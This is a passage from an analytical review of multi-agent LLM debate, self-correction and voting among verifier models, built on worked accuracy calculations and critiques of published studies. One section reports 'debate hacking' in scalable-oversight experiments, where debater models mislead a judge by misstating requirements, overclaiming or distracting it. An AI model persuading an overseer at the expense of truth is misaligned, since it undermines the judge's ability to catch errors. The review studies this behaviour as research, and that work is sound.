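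On GSM-Hard, Qwen's average agent was slightly more accurate after debate than after isolated revision, but the team's vote was less accurate. The agents were right 56.1% of the time after debate and 54.0% after isolated revision. The vote was right 58.8% of the time after debate and 61.0% after isolated revision. Voting therefore added 7.0 points when the agents had worked alone, but only 2.7 when they had read one another's answers. Llama showed the same reversal on both tests.

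Revision after criticism can turn right answers wrong through the loss of independence described in the previous section. Suppose four of ten isolated agents have the right answer and the other six make six different mistakes, so the right answer wins the vote. If discussion persuades three of the six to share a mistake and two of the right agents to join them, the right answer loses by five votes to two. Discussion may have corrected enough agents on other questions to raise the agents' average accuracy, but the team now gets this question wrong when it would have got it right without discussion.

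### What happens to the answers that agents change?

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) argues that debate and self-correction often disappoint because agents that reject an answer usually fail to replace it with a right one. The paper examines 14 groups of runs, each with one model, one test and one method. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 1B, and the tests covered mathematics and science. Either three agents debated for five rounds, or one agent reviewed its own answer once. Across the groups, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong after the change.

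The paper counts any change of answer as a detection. This is a rough measure, since an agent may change its answer by accident or copy a neighbour without finding an error. The count also includes some changes of notation, such as 12π becoming 37.7.

Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. In the sum from the first section, where the right answer is −122, an agent that changes −244 to 1944 is still wrong. Nilayam and colleagues count such changes together with those that turn a right answer wrong. The high share of wrong results therefore doesn't support their inference that adding agents or rounds can't improve expected accuracy unless that share falls.

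Its own results include a counterexample. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% when it debated problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, even though 84% of its 431 changes led to wrong answers. Most of the gain came in the first exchange, and Nilayam and colleagues attribute this to voting.

The paper reports that fewer than 2% of changes replaced a right answer. If so, debate should have helped even Llama 3.2 1B, which had the highest share of changes that ended in a wrong answer. Its agents made 426 changes in debates on GSM8K. About 27 produced a right answer, and at most 8 could have turned a right answer wrong. But accuracy fell from 42% to 33%.

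Voting might explain that result. If two wrong agents disagree at first and then settle on the same mistake, they can outvote a third agent whose answer was right all along. Self-correction is a harder test of the 2% figure because it involves only one agent and no vote.

When Llama reviewed its own answers to GSM8K, it made 159 changes, about 18 of which corrected a mistake. If at most 3 of the changes spoiled a right answer, accuracy should have risen, but it fell by 10 points. The paper's counts imply 100 questions answered three times each, or 300 answers, so the drop was a net loss of 30 right answers. Since Llama corrected about 18, it must have spoiled about 48, or 30% of its changes. The paper's count leaves out replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer, but there were too few of these to account for the difference.

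When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), it changed 126 of them, and about 43 of the changes were corrections. Since accuracy fell by 2 points, it must have changed more than 43 right answers to wrong ones, which is over a third of its changes.

So the figure of under 2% can't be right for these runs, and revision damaged many more right answers than the paper reports. Its main measurement still shows that most changes did not correct a wrong answer. How often agents changed their answers varied far more between models. In debates on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed 9.2% of its answers from one round to the next, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed only 1.3%.

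It is hard to tell why agents abandon right answers, even from transcripts. Two annotators working with Nilayam and colleagues each read 50 changes from right to wrong and classified the cause as self-doubt, a slip in recalculating, giving in to a particular argument, or something else. They agreed on 72% of the cases and most often disagreed over whether the cause was self-doubt or a slip. The cause is also unclear in the die problem, where GPT-4o-mini mentioned the other agents' insights but may instead have made a new calculation error.

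### When a right minority loses

In medicine, one specialist may notice what the others miss. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six systems in which agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and combine their views. The models included DeepSeek-V3.2 for text and Gemini 3 Flash for images. An automated auditor checked the discussions in 14,400 test cases for ten kinds of failure.

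In one case, a radiology agent correctly noticed enlarged ventricles in a scan, but there were two votes for normal ventricles, and the step that combined the opinions went with the majority. The auditor found that a wrong consensus had overruled a correct minority in 5.11% of all cases. The rate was 3.75% when a system first combined its agents' views and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Cases that reach a third round are probably the ones on which agents still disagree, so they offer more opportunities to overrule someone. The rise therefore doesn't show that longer discussion makes agents less tolerant of dissent.

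The rates are also approximate. When medical experts checked a sample covering all ten kinds of failure, they rejected 48 of the 200 failures the auditor reported and found 6 failures among 200 cases it had passed. Errors of that size matter when the failure occurs in only about 5% of cases.

A team can also abandon a right answer because the agent that gave it misread the evidence. In one case, an agent chose the correct option for a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues found that in 98.42% of cases, agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of returning to the source, so a false observation had a good chance of going uncorrected.

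When a correct minority is overruled, discussion isn't always the cause. The radiology agent would also have lost a simple vote, so discussion failed to recover the right answer but didn't turn a right result into a wrong one. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) count these two outcomes separately. They tested teams of open models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, on questions about finance, medicine, ethics and general knowledge, and on questions that require combining several facts.

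In 20.7% of the debates, the initial majority was wrong but the final answer was right. In only 3.6%, a right majority ended up wrong. Discussion therefore corrected far more results than it spoiled, although Pitre and colleagues don't compare it with further independent attempts, which might also have corrected some of the errors. But agents who were right at the start and in the minority lost in 13.5% of all debates and prevailed in 5.8%, so they won less than a third of the time.

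Whether debate did more good than harm depended heavily on the subject. On medical questions, it corrected a wrong majority in 56.2% of cases and overturned a right one in 0.4%. On ethical judgements, the figures were 3.3% and 12.3%, and right minorities lost about 15 times as often as they prevailed. Pitre and colleagues describe the medical debates as relying more on evidence. An agent that disputes a diagnosis can point to a symptom or a test result, but an ethical dispute may offer nothing comparable to check, leaving agents to go mainly by how many are on each side.

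## Do several verifiers find more errors than one?

Verifiers that vote on whether an answer is correct don't change its text, so the vote can't damage a correct answer the way revision can. The vote can still produce a worse verdict than a single verifier would, depending on how many objections it takes to flag an answer and how often the verifiers make the same mistakes.

### How many objections should it take?

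Suppose three verifiers each flag 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, like the verifier in the first section, and err independently. All three miss a wrong answer with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%, so at least one objects 97.3% of the time. More generally, if each of n independent verifiers flags an answer with probability q, the chance that at least k of them flag it is

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

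where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j verifiers out of n. Setting q to 0.7 gives the group's recall, and setting it to 0.2 gives its false-alarm rate. The table shows the results for a batch in which 20 of 100 answers are wrong.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 70% | 20% | 47% | 0.56 |
| Flag if any of three objects | 97% | 49% | 33% | 0.50 |
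| Flag if at least two object | 78% | 10% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Flag only if all three object | 34% | 1% | 91% | 0.50 |

Only the majority rule improves both recall and the false-alarm rate. Each of the other two rules improves one and worsens the other, and a single verifier could get a similar result by becoming stricter or more lenient.

A majority vote moves each rate further from 50%, which helps here because recall starts above 50% and the false-alarm rate starts below it. But if each verifier catches only 25% of wrong answers, a majority of three catches 16%, while flagging on any objection catches 58%. Flagging on any objection also produces more false alarms as the group grows. With ten independent verifiers that each have a false-alarm rate of 20%, at least one will object to 89% of right answers.

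The 70% recall and 20% false-alarm rate are assumed, as is the verifiers' independence. If the three verifiers always give the same verdict, every rule gives the same result as a single verifier, and F1 stays at 0.56. If they give identical verdicts on a random half of the answers and independent verdicts on the rest, the majority has a recall of 74%, a false-alarm rate of 15% and an F1 of 0.63, which is slightly less than half of the gain from full independence.

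### What if the judges accept almost everything?

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers with very low recall. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 then judged all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, usually because it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't there.

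Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness bias. It is easy to overlook because a judge that accepted all of this feedback would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

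A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four of the 14 judges veto a piece of feedback raised this to 30.9%, while the group still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But most of the vetoes were wrong. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 75 would be invalid, and the veto would catch 23 of them but also reject about 42 valid ones. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so it might work less well on new data.

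The judges missed many of the same errors. If each had independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, all 14 would have missed only about 2% of it. Instead, all 14 missed the same 26% to 29% (the paper gives both figures). No voting rule can catch an error that no judge reports, so rejecting feedback whenever any judge objected would have caught at most 74% of the invalid feedback. It would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback, because all 14 judges approved only 58% of it.

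Although overlap limits how many errors a group can find, it helped the majority vote. If fourteen judges with a recall of 25% were independent, their majority vote would catch less than 4% of invalid items. The actual vote caught 19.2% because some errors were obvious enough for many judges to notice.

If the aim is only to estimate how many answers are wrong, the judges' bias can be corrected without finding the individual errors. Suppose a share p of the answers is right, and a judge accepts a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones. It will then accept

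pa + (1 − p)b

of all answers. With 90% of answers right, a judge that accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones will accept 93.9%. Anyone who knows a and b can work backwards from 93.9% to 90%. Jain and colleagues estimated these rates from human labels. With five labelled sets of feedback, their largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback in the sixth was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. The method assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every generator, and it doesn't show which answers to reject.

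These judges date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also differ in strictness. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) judged individual claims by majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini was the strictest, and it disagreed with Claude on 22.1% of the claims. Disagreement alone can't show whether Gemini was finding errors that Claude missed or rejecting sound claims.

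### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

One fatal flaw invalidates a proof, so it is natural to reject a proof after a single objection. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. In the simple version, a model checks the whole proof several times, and the system rejects the proof if any check finds a critical error.

In the progressive version, the model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. It always sees the full proof but has to focus on one part. The system stops after the first round that finds an error, so it spends few checks on obvious failures. With three rounds, it makes at most seven checks.

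The main test used 300 solutions to olympiad problems. A solution counted as correct only if human graders gave it full marks. The score was balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions rejected and the share of correct solutions accepted. Unlike ordinary F1, it doesn't depend on what share of the solutions are wrong. The token figures in the table weight input and output tokens by price.

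| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 0.78 | 2,976 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve checks | 0.87 | 35,676 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, three rounds | 0.85 | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One check | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Twelve checks | 0.77 | 40,667 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, three rounds | 0.79 | 11,680 |

Progressive checking raised GPT-5-mini's recall from about 68% to 84%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. A majority vote among repeated checks barely changed the score, because the 68% average combines flaws that the model nearly always finds with flaws that it usually misses. A majority of independent checks would improve recall if each check had a 68% chance of finding every flaw, but it lowers the chance of finding a flaw that each check usually misses. If each check has a 30% chance of finding a particular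 flaw, a majority of three will find it 22% of the time, while at least one of the three will find it 66% of the time. The vote among five attempts at finding faulty table cells failed for much the same reason.

Had the twelve checks been independent, the single-objection rule would also have rejected far more correct proofs. If each check had wrongly objected to 8% of correct proofs, more than 60% of those proofs would have drawn at least one objection. GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 of 0.87 would be impossible if the rule rejected more than 23% of correct proofs, so the mistaken objections must have fallen repeatedly on the same proofs. The overlap between checks that makes a majority vote ineffective also keeps the single-objection rule from rejecting most correct proofs.

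Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed cases in which progressive checking had rejected a proof that the graders had marked as right. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 8 of 10 objections identified a critical error that the graders had missed. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 identified such an error, 9 identified minor errors, and 2 were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The benchmark therefore overstates the false-alarm rate of the stronger models, though the researchers were reviewing their own method.

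The review covered only proofs marked as right, so it did not test whether objections to the other proofs were valid. A verifier gets credit for rejecting a wrong proof even if its objection is unfounded, and more checks give it more chances to do so. Since almost all of Qwen's reviewed false alarms were unfounded, some of its gain in recall probably came from unfounded objections to proofs that happened to be wrong. Such rejections are still useful for filtering proofs, but a generator that acted on the objections would try to fix the wrong thing.

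In a small test on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro Preview revised its proofs until the verifier accepted them. It scored 22 of 42 points with progressive checking, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof and 13 with no verification.

### Do different models make better partners?

If copies of one model miss too many of the same errors, a different model might catch some of them. In *MAMM-REFINE*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared using copies of one model with using different models to check and correct summaries of interviews and meetings. They split the task into three steps: detecting sentences that the source didn't support, explaining what was wrong with them, and correcting the summary. Either one agent did a step alone, or two agents discussed it for up to ten rounds.

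The table gives balanced accuracy for detection, which is the average of the share of unfaithful sentences caught and the share of faithful sentences accepted. The last column gives an automatic checker's faithfulness scores for the corrected summaries. The original summaries scored 78.3 on this measure. In the rows with two agents, each agent read the other's correction and then revised its own.

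| Agents | Detection, interviews | Detection, meetings | Faithfulness after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.1% | 76.5% | 84.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 72.7% | 77.7% | 82.8 |
| Two GPT-4o agents | 72.5% | 75.5% | 85.2 |
| Two Claude agents | 72.5% | 76.1% | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 74.3% | 80.2% | 81.4 |

In the detection tests, the mixed pair beat the better of its two models by 1.6 and 2.5 points, while pairs of identical models gained almost nothing or did slightly worse. For rewriting, the mixed pair scored 81.4, below the two models' solo average of 83.7. Parmar and colleagues reported the same split between better detection and worse generation for table cleaning. The split here is modest, though, and each detection test had only about 325 sentences, so a gain of 1.6 points could easily be luck.

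Rewriting scores fell because the agents revised their own corrections after reading each other's. When the mixed pair voted on finished corrections instead, it scored 83.4, close to the average of the two models alone. Two Claude agents scored 82.5 when they voted and 79.1 when they revised. Wan and colleagues therefore used the mixed pair for detection, but had two Claude agents choose among critiques and two GPT-4o agents choose among corrections. Compared with GPT-4o doing all three steps alone, this combination raised the faithfulness score by 3.2 points on interviews, 0.8 on meetings and 1.0 on a third dataset.

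Wan and colleagues say that detection is the step that benefits most from using several models, but discussion between the models may have contributed little to that benefit. In an analysis of 813 sentences, the two agents agreed on 751 before any discussion. They settled another 50 after one round, with a balanced accuracy of 52.7%. Picking one of their two opposite verdicts at random would have scored 50%, because one of them had to be right. On the few sentences that took longer, the agents did no better than chance.

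Detection improved even though the models were poor at settling disputes, possibly because the discussions usually ended with a flag. Sentences on which two models disagree probably contain errors more often than other sentences do, so flagging them would catch many errors and raise few false alarms across the whole test. A rule that flags a sentence when either model objects might have done as well.

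A system can also recognise that a sentence is wrong without identifying what is wrong with it. The mixed pair's explanations during error detection named the same error as the human annotators in only 57.0% of cases. With a separate step for writing critiques, the figure rose to between 67% and 70% for single agents and for pairs that chose among critiques. In most of the remaining cases, the system found no error at all.

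A second verifier also has to be good enough. GPT-4o's score for detecting errors in interview summaries fell slightly, from 72.1% to 71.1%, when it was paired with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Adding Gemini 1.5 Flash to the detection step of the best system did not help either. The faithfulness score of the final summaries went from 84.9 to 84.7.

*MedGuards* (2026) similarly divides the checking of medical text among separate agents that detect, locate and correct errors. When the agents disagree, the system takes their confidence into account. The system outperformed earlier methods on four datasets in three languages. But because its agents do different jobs, the result is better evidence for dividing up the work than for asking several verifiers the same question.

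### Counting approvals to choose an answer

In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) used many verifiers to choose among answers. They started with 20 verifiers, all running GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash with different instructions, such as to check logic, arithmetic or units. For each type of question, they kept the set that worked best on practice questions. A generator then wrote 16 answers, each verifier approved or rejected every answer, and the system returned the one with the most approvals.

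Ranking candidates by how many approvals they get avoids having to set a threshold. A judge that approves everything adds one point to every candidate, which doesn't affect the ranking but would make it harder for a majority vote to reject anything. A specialist can cause the same problem. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier responsible for unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the solution had no units to convert.

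On competition mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 52.7% of the time with one answer, 59.0% with a majority vote among 16 answers and 66.0% when verifiers chose the answer. Across eight generators and four tests, choosing by verifier approvals beat the vote in 25 of 32 comparisons, lost in 6 and tied in 1. It never beat the vote when GPT-4o was the generator. GPT-4o was stronger than the models checking its answers, and the study of the generation-verification gap found that a stronger generator's remaining errors are harder to spot.

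Adding verifiers usually raised accuracy, but by less each time. To see whether variety mattered, Lifshitz and colleagues compared the selected set of verifiers with repeated use of its best member. On general knowledge, the varied set scored 0.4 to 2.3 points higher. On difficult science questions, it scored anywhere from 8 points higher to 6 points lower, depending on the generator, but that test had only 100 questions.

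This method also takes more compute than a vote, because every verifier has to read every candidate. The vote did better when compute was limited, but with more compute it levelled off at about 61% on competition mathematics, while the verifiers reached 69% by choosing among 256 answers. These results show that combined verdicts can identify the better answers among several, but not how many wrong answers the verifiers would have caught if they had seen only one answer to each question.

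### What happens when verifiers argue?

*Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests a setup in which two models argue over whether a response contains an error, and a judge then decides. The judge used the same model as the first debater. The responses came from RealMistake, a benchmark of mistakes by GPT-4 and Llama 2 on three tasks: writing a mathematics problem to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered.

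In the competitive version, the debaters defended opposite verdicts and tried to win. In the collaborative version, called ColMAD, they worked together to find the truth and fill in points the other had missed. The collaborative debaters also had to name a way their own claim might fail and state how confident they were, so cooperation wasn't the only difference.

Chen and colleagues report F1 and F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. With GPT-4o-mini as judge and Llama 3.1 70B as the second debater, average F1 on GPT-4's responses was 74.9 for GPT-4o-mini alone, 61.1 after competitive debate and 76.3 after collaborative debate. The corresponding F2 scores were 82.2, 57.3 and 86.3. The paper's text reports losses from competition of up to 13% in F1 and 15% in F2, but this pair lost almost 14 points of F1 and 25 of F2. With DeepSeek-R1 as the second debater, F1 fell as low as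 32.3.

F1 and F2 combine precision and recall with different weights, so the two scores together determine both values. The table gives the values calculated from the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Llama, with recall first and precision second.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini alone | Competitive debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing mathematics problems | 98%, 66% | 66%, 68% | 100%, 64% |
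| Checking claims | 88%, 66% | 61%, 72% | 94%, 63% |
| Deciding whether a question is answerable | 78%, 64% | 39%, 71% | 90%, 65% |

Competition mainly made the judge accept wrong responses. Collaboration made it flag more responses, but precision fell slightly on two of the three tasks, so some or all of the improvement on those two may come from a lower threshold for flagging. F2 weights recall more heavily than precision, so a verifier can score well by flagging too much. If 60% of the responses were wrong, a verifier that flagged every response would have an F1 of 75 and an F2 of 88. The answerability task gives better evidence that collaboration helped the judge, because recall rose by 12 points and precision also rose slightly.

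Chen and colleagues attribute the losses from competition to what they call debate hacking, in which debaters try to persuade the judge at the expense of the truth. They describe debaters that misstated the task's requirements, made overconfident claims, or drew attention to side issues. In one debate about a mathematics problem that had to meet certain requirements, a debater misled the judge by insisting that the cost of a scooter was unnecessary.

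The paper also makes a theoretical argument, in which an ideal judge starts with the odds that the response is wrong, based on the debaters' initial reasoning. The judge then multiplies those odds by how much more likely each message is if the response is wrong than if it is right. Suppose the initial odds are three to one that the response is wrong. A message that is three times as likely when the response is right would make the odds even. But if dishonest debaters would send the same message either way, the judge learns nothing from it, and the odds stay at three to one.

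Let R₀ be the error rate of an ideal judge that sees only the initial reasoning. Chen and colleagues prove that in their model of competition, the judge's error rate is also R₀. The judge does no worse because it can ignore the debate, and the debaters can keep it from doing better by revealing nothing. In their model of collaboration, the error rate is at most R₀, and it is lower whenever the debate adds information about the right verdict.

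This comparison assumes much of its conclusion, because the proof uses the worst outcome for the judge under competition and the best under collaboration. In a real contest, the debater on the right side wants to expose the other's false claims, which can inform the judge. The proof also can't explain why competition made the verdicts worse, since an ideal judge would do no worse after listening. Verdicts get worse only if the judge is gullible, and the experiments suggest that some models are more gullible than others. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama swapped roles, making Llama the judge, F1 after competitive debate was 73.4 instead of 61.1.

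Chen and colleagues also tested a much simpler way to combine two models' verdicts, which kept the verdict if the models agreed and picked one at random if they disagreed. On GPT-4's responses, this simpler method had a higher F1 than competitive debate in seven of eight pairings, but a lower F1 than collaborative debate in all eight. Collaborative debate also beat the better of the two models alone in seven pairings. The largest gain was for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 80.0 together, compared with 75.4 for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

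Before running the debates, Chen and colleagues estimated how much a pair of models could gain if the judge always sided with whichever model was right. For GPT-4 and Llama 2, such a judge would have removed more than 30% of the better model's errors. But this estimate is weak evidence that two models have complementary knowledge. With only two possible verdicts, two models guessing at random would disagree half the time, and a judge that always picked the right one would halve their errors.

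Competition doesn't always mislead the judge. In the tests of newer models on code and logic problems described earlier, debate improved the verdicts in most pairings.

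## When does acting on criticism rescue more answers than it ruins?

Criticism changes a system's accuracy only through the answers that the generator rewrites, so the result depends on how often the critic flags right and wrong answers and on what happens to them afterwards. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, s the critic's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Let r be the chance that revising a flagged wrong answer makes it right, and d the chance that revising a flagged right answer makes it wrong. If unflagged answers stay unchanged, then

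change in accuracy = (1 − p)·s·r − p·f·d

The first term is the share of answers rescued, and the second is the share damaged. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same balance but combines s·r into a correction rate and f·d into a corruption rate. Anyone who knows which answers were right before and after revision can calculate both rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, had already similarly split self-correction into the right answers a model keeps and the wrong ones it fixes.

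The verifier from the first section flags 14 of 20 wrong answers and 16 of 80 right ones, so a flag raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% to 47%. If revision corrected 30% of the flagged wrong answers and ruined 80% of the flagged right ones, it would rescue 4.2 answers and ruin 12.8. Accuracy would fall by 8.6 points even though error detection had improved.

The table applies the same assumed values of r and d to three independent critics. In the last column, an expert who is always right replaces the generator.

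| Rule | Flags per 100 answers | Flags that are right | Change if the generator rewrites | Change if an expert corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 30 | 47% | −8.6 | +14.0 |
| Any of three objects | 58.5 | 33% | −25.4 | +19.5 |
| At least two object | 24 | 65% | −2.0 | +15.7 |
| All three object | 7.5 | 91% | +1.5 | +6.9 |

Requiring unanimity to flag an answer is the best rule for rewriting but the worst for expert review. Rewriting rescues more answers than it ruins only if the share of flags that are right exceeds d/(r + d), where r is the chance that rewriting fixes a wrong answer and d is the chance that it ruins a right one. That threshold is 73% here, and only unanimity exceeds it. The expert never spoils an answer, so extra flags only take up the expert's time.

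The ranking also depends on how well the generator revises. If r were 90% and d 10%, the required precision would drop to 10%. Acting on any objection would then add 13.6 points, while waiting for unanimity would add 6.1.

### What does a generator do when told that a right answer is wrong?

A fully obedient generator would have a d of 100%, which is worse than 80%. If a question has only one right answer and the generator already has it, obeying the critic means replacing that answer with a wrong one.

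A generator that simply tried again would do much less damage. Suppose it has an 80% chance of getting any question right, and answers each flagged question afresh. Then r is 80% and d is 20%, and the same single critic that cost 8.6 points adds 8.0. If the chance of success on a question is q, fresh attempts at flagged answers change accuracy on that question by

q(1 − q)(s − f)

If the generator starts again whenever the critic flags an answer, it rescues at least as many answers as it ruins on average, as long as the critic flags wrong answers to each question more often than right ones. The gain shrinks if some questions are nearly always answered correctly and others nearly always incorrectly, because a second attempt then rarely changes whether the answer is right. An imperfect critic that meets this condition causes a loss only if the generator responds to criticism in a way that is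 worse than starting again.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revising an answer with making a fresh attempt. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed their own answers without new information. On multiple-choice mathematics, four showed no significant difference between revising and starting fresh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when revising. When the task was to predict the ratings of film reviews, all five models' revised predictions were further from the true ratings than their fresh ones.

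People who revised their own mathematics answers improved from 83.0% to 88.0%, while Claude fell from 82.9% to 81.5%. Since both started at almost the same accuracy, the difference must come from which answers they changed and how well they changed them. People revised less often than the models, and more of their revisions helped. Tao and colleagues also told models when an answer was wrong. Some models then corrected their answers more often than a random reshuffle would, and others less often, so even perfect error detection doesn't guarantee good corrections.

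### Why can the same critic hurt a better generator?

Rearranging the balance shows how much correction is needed to offset a given amount of damage:

s·r > f·d × p/(1 − p)

At 75% initial accuracy, the correction rate must be three times the corruption rate for criticism to break even. At 95%, it must be 19 times the corruption rate. The single critic in the example has a correction rate of 21% and a corruption rate of 16%, so it helps only if fewer than 57% of the initial answers are right. It would raise accuracy by 6.2 percentage points from a starting point of 40%, but lower it by 14.2 points from 95%.

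GPT-4's self-review of school mathematics, described earlier, shows how little a strong generator can gain from acting on criticism. GPT-4 started with 191 right answers out of 200 and had 183 after one round. Reitich points out that it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, depending on how many of the nine wrong ones it fixed. Even if it had fixed all nine, spoiling 5% of its right answers would have cancelled the gain.

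In his own experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing Mistral's worked solutions. The effect of seeing a solution can be counted the same way as the effect of criticism. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (27%), so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. If Llama had started at Mistral's initial accuracy of 34.6%, the same two rates would have raised its accuracy by 16 points.

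With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers, made 10 right ones wrong, and reached 85.2%. This is barely above Llama's score alone, so most of the gain could have come from copying the stronger model.

The calculation for a different starting accuracy assumes the rates stay the same, but they may not. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and the rest included mistakes in logic or in setting up the problem. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds, while DeepSeek stopped at 20%. If this pattern is general, a better generator has a lower r as well as a higher p.

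The content of a message matters too. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given only the task and its program, and 100 when also given material written by Mistral. To keep the number of passing programs the same, it would have had to repair 28 of the 603 programs that had failed at first, or 100 with Mistral's material. The experiment didn't measure repairs.

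### Does a stricter rule help in practice?

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested rules like those in the example. Eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters judged their own answers to mathematics, science and common-sense questions. If an answer was flagged, the model looked for its first faulty step and rewrote the answer from there, and it could repeat this several times.

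| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 68.3% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine verdicts | 94.6% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Majority of nine | 70.2% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine verdicts | 34.7% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

As in the example, acting on any objection did the most damage and requiring unanimity did the least. But requiring unanimity barely changed the initial accuracy below which revision helps. With these rates, acting on one verdict would raise accuracy only if fewer than 36% of the first answers were right, and requiring unanimity would raise it only if fewer than 37% were. In the example, switching from one verdict to unanimity raised that threshold from 57% to 94%.

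The example assumed that r and d are the same under every rule. We can estimate r as the share of wrong answers that were corrected, divided by recall, which gives about 9% for all four rules. Similarly, d can be estimated as the share of right answers that were ruined, divided by the share that were flagged. This gives about 33% with one verdict and over 100% with unanimity. A value above 100% is possible only because a model could revise an answer several times, so these estimates are rough. Still, d seems to have risen as the rule became stricter. This may be because a right answer that draws nine objections is one that the model reached by luck and would rarely reach again.

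### What happens over several rounds?

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the two rates to repeated revision. If they stay constant, accuracy moves towards

s·r / (s·r + f·d)

With the single critic, accuracy falls from 80% to 71% after one round and 66% after two, and approaches the break-even point of 57%. A generator that started below 57% would rise towards that figure.

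In practice, the rates change from round to round. Samanta and colleagues found that models flagged more of their right answers in later rounds. In runs that reached the round limit, revision spoiled 77.4% of the answers that were right at first and corrected 5.4% of those that were wrong. In runs that ended because the model accepted its answer, revision spoiled 2.5% and corrected 6.4%.

The reported net gain of 3.9 points comes from subtracting 2.5 from 6.4. But the 6.4% is a share of the answers that were wrong at first, and the 2.5% is a share of those that were right, so accuracy improves only if fewer than 72% of the answers were right at first. The revised system went back to the first answer whenever the model never settled on an acceptable one, and its accuracy rose in nearly every round.

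An accurate critic makes further rounds safer. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (2024), models improved for up to three rounds when the criticism came from the answer key, but began to get worse after about one round of their own criticism. The risk also depends on the form of the answer. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that open-ended answers improved quickly at first and then increasingly changed from right to wrong. Multiple-choice answers were much more stable, but models seldom corrected the wrong ones.

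### The published condition

Parmar and colleagues proposed a simpler version of the balance to explain their data-cleaning results. They write p_g for the generator's accuracy, p_c for the critic's accuracy and p_r for the chance of a successful repair. Debate should help when

(1 − p_g)·p_c·p_r > p_g·(1 − p_c)

This is the general formula with s = p_c, f = 1 − p_c, r = p_r and d = 1. It assumes that the critic is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and that every false alarm ruins a right answer.

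The first assumption can reverse the prediction. In the example, three critics who must all agree judge 86% of answers correctly, because they accept nearly all the right ones. With a p_c of 86% and a p_r of 30%, the condition predicts a loss, but the critics' actual recall and false-alarm rate give a gain, even if every false alarm ruins an answer.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p_g)(1 − p_c) gives the form in which the paper usually states the condition:

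p_c/(1 − p_c) × p_r > p_g/(1 − p_g)

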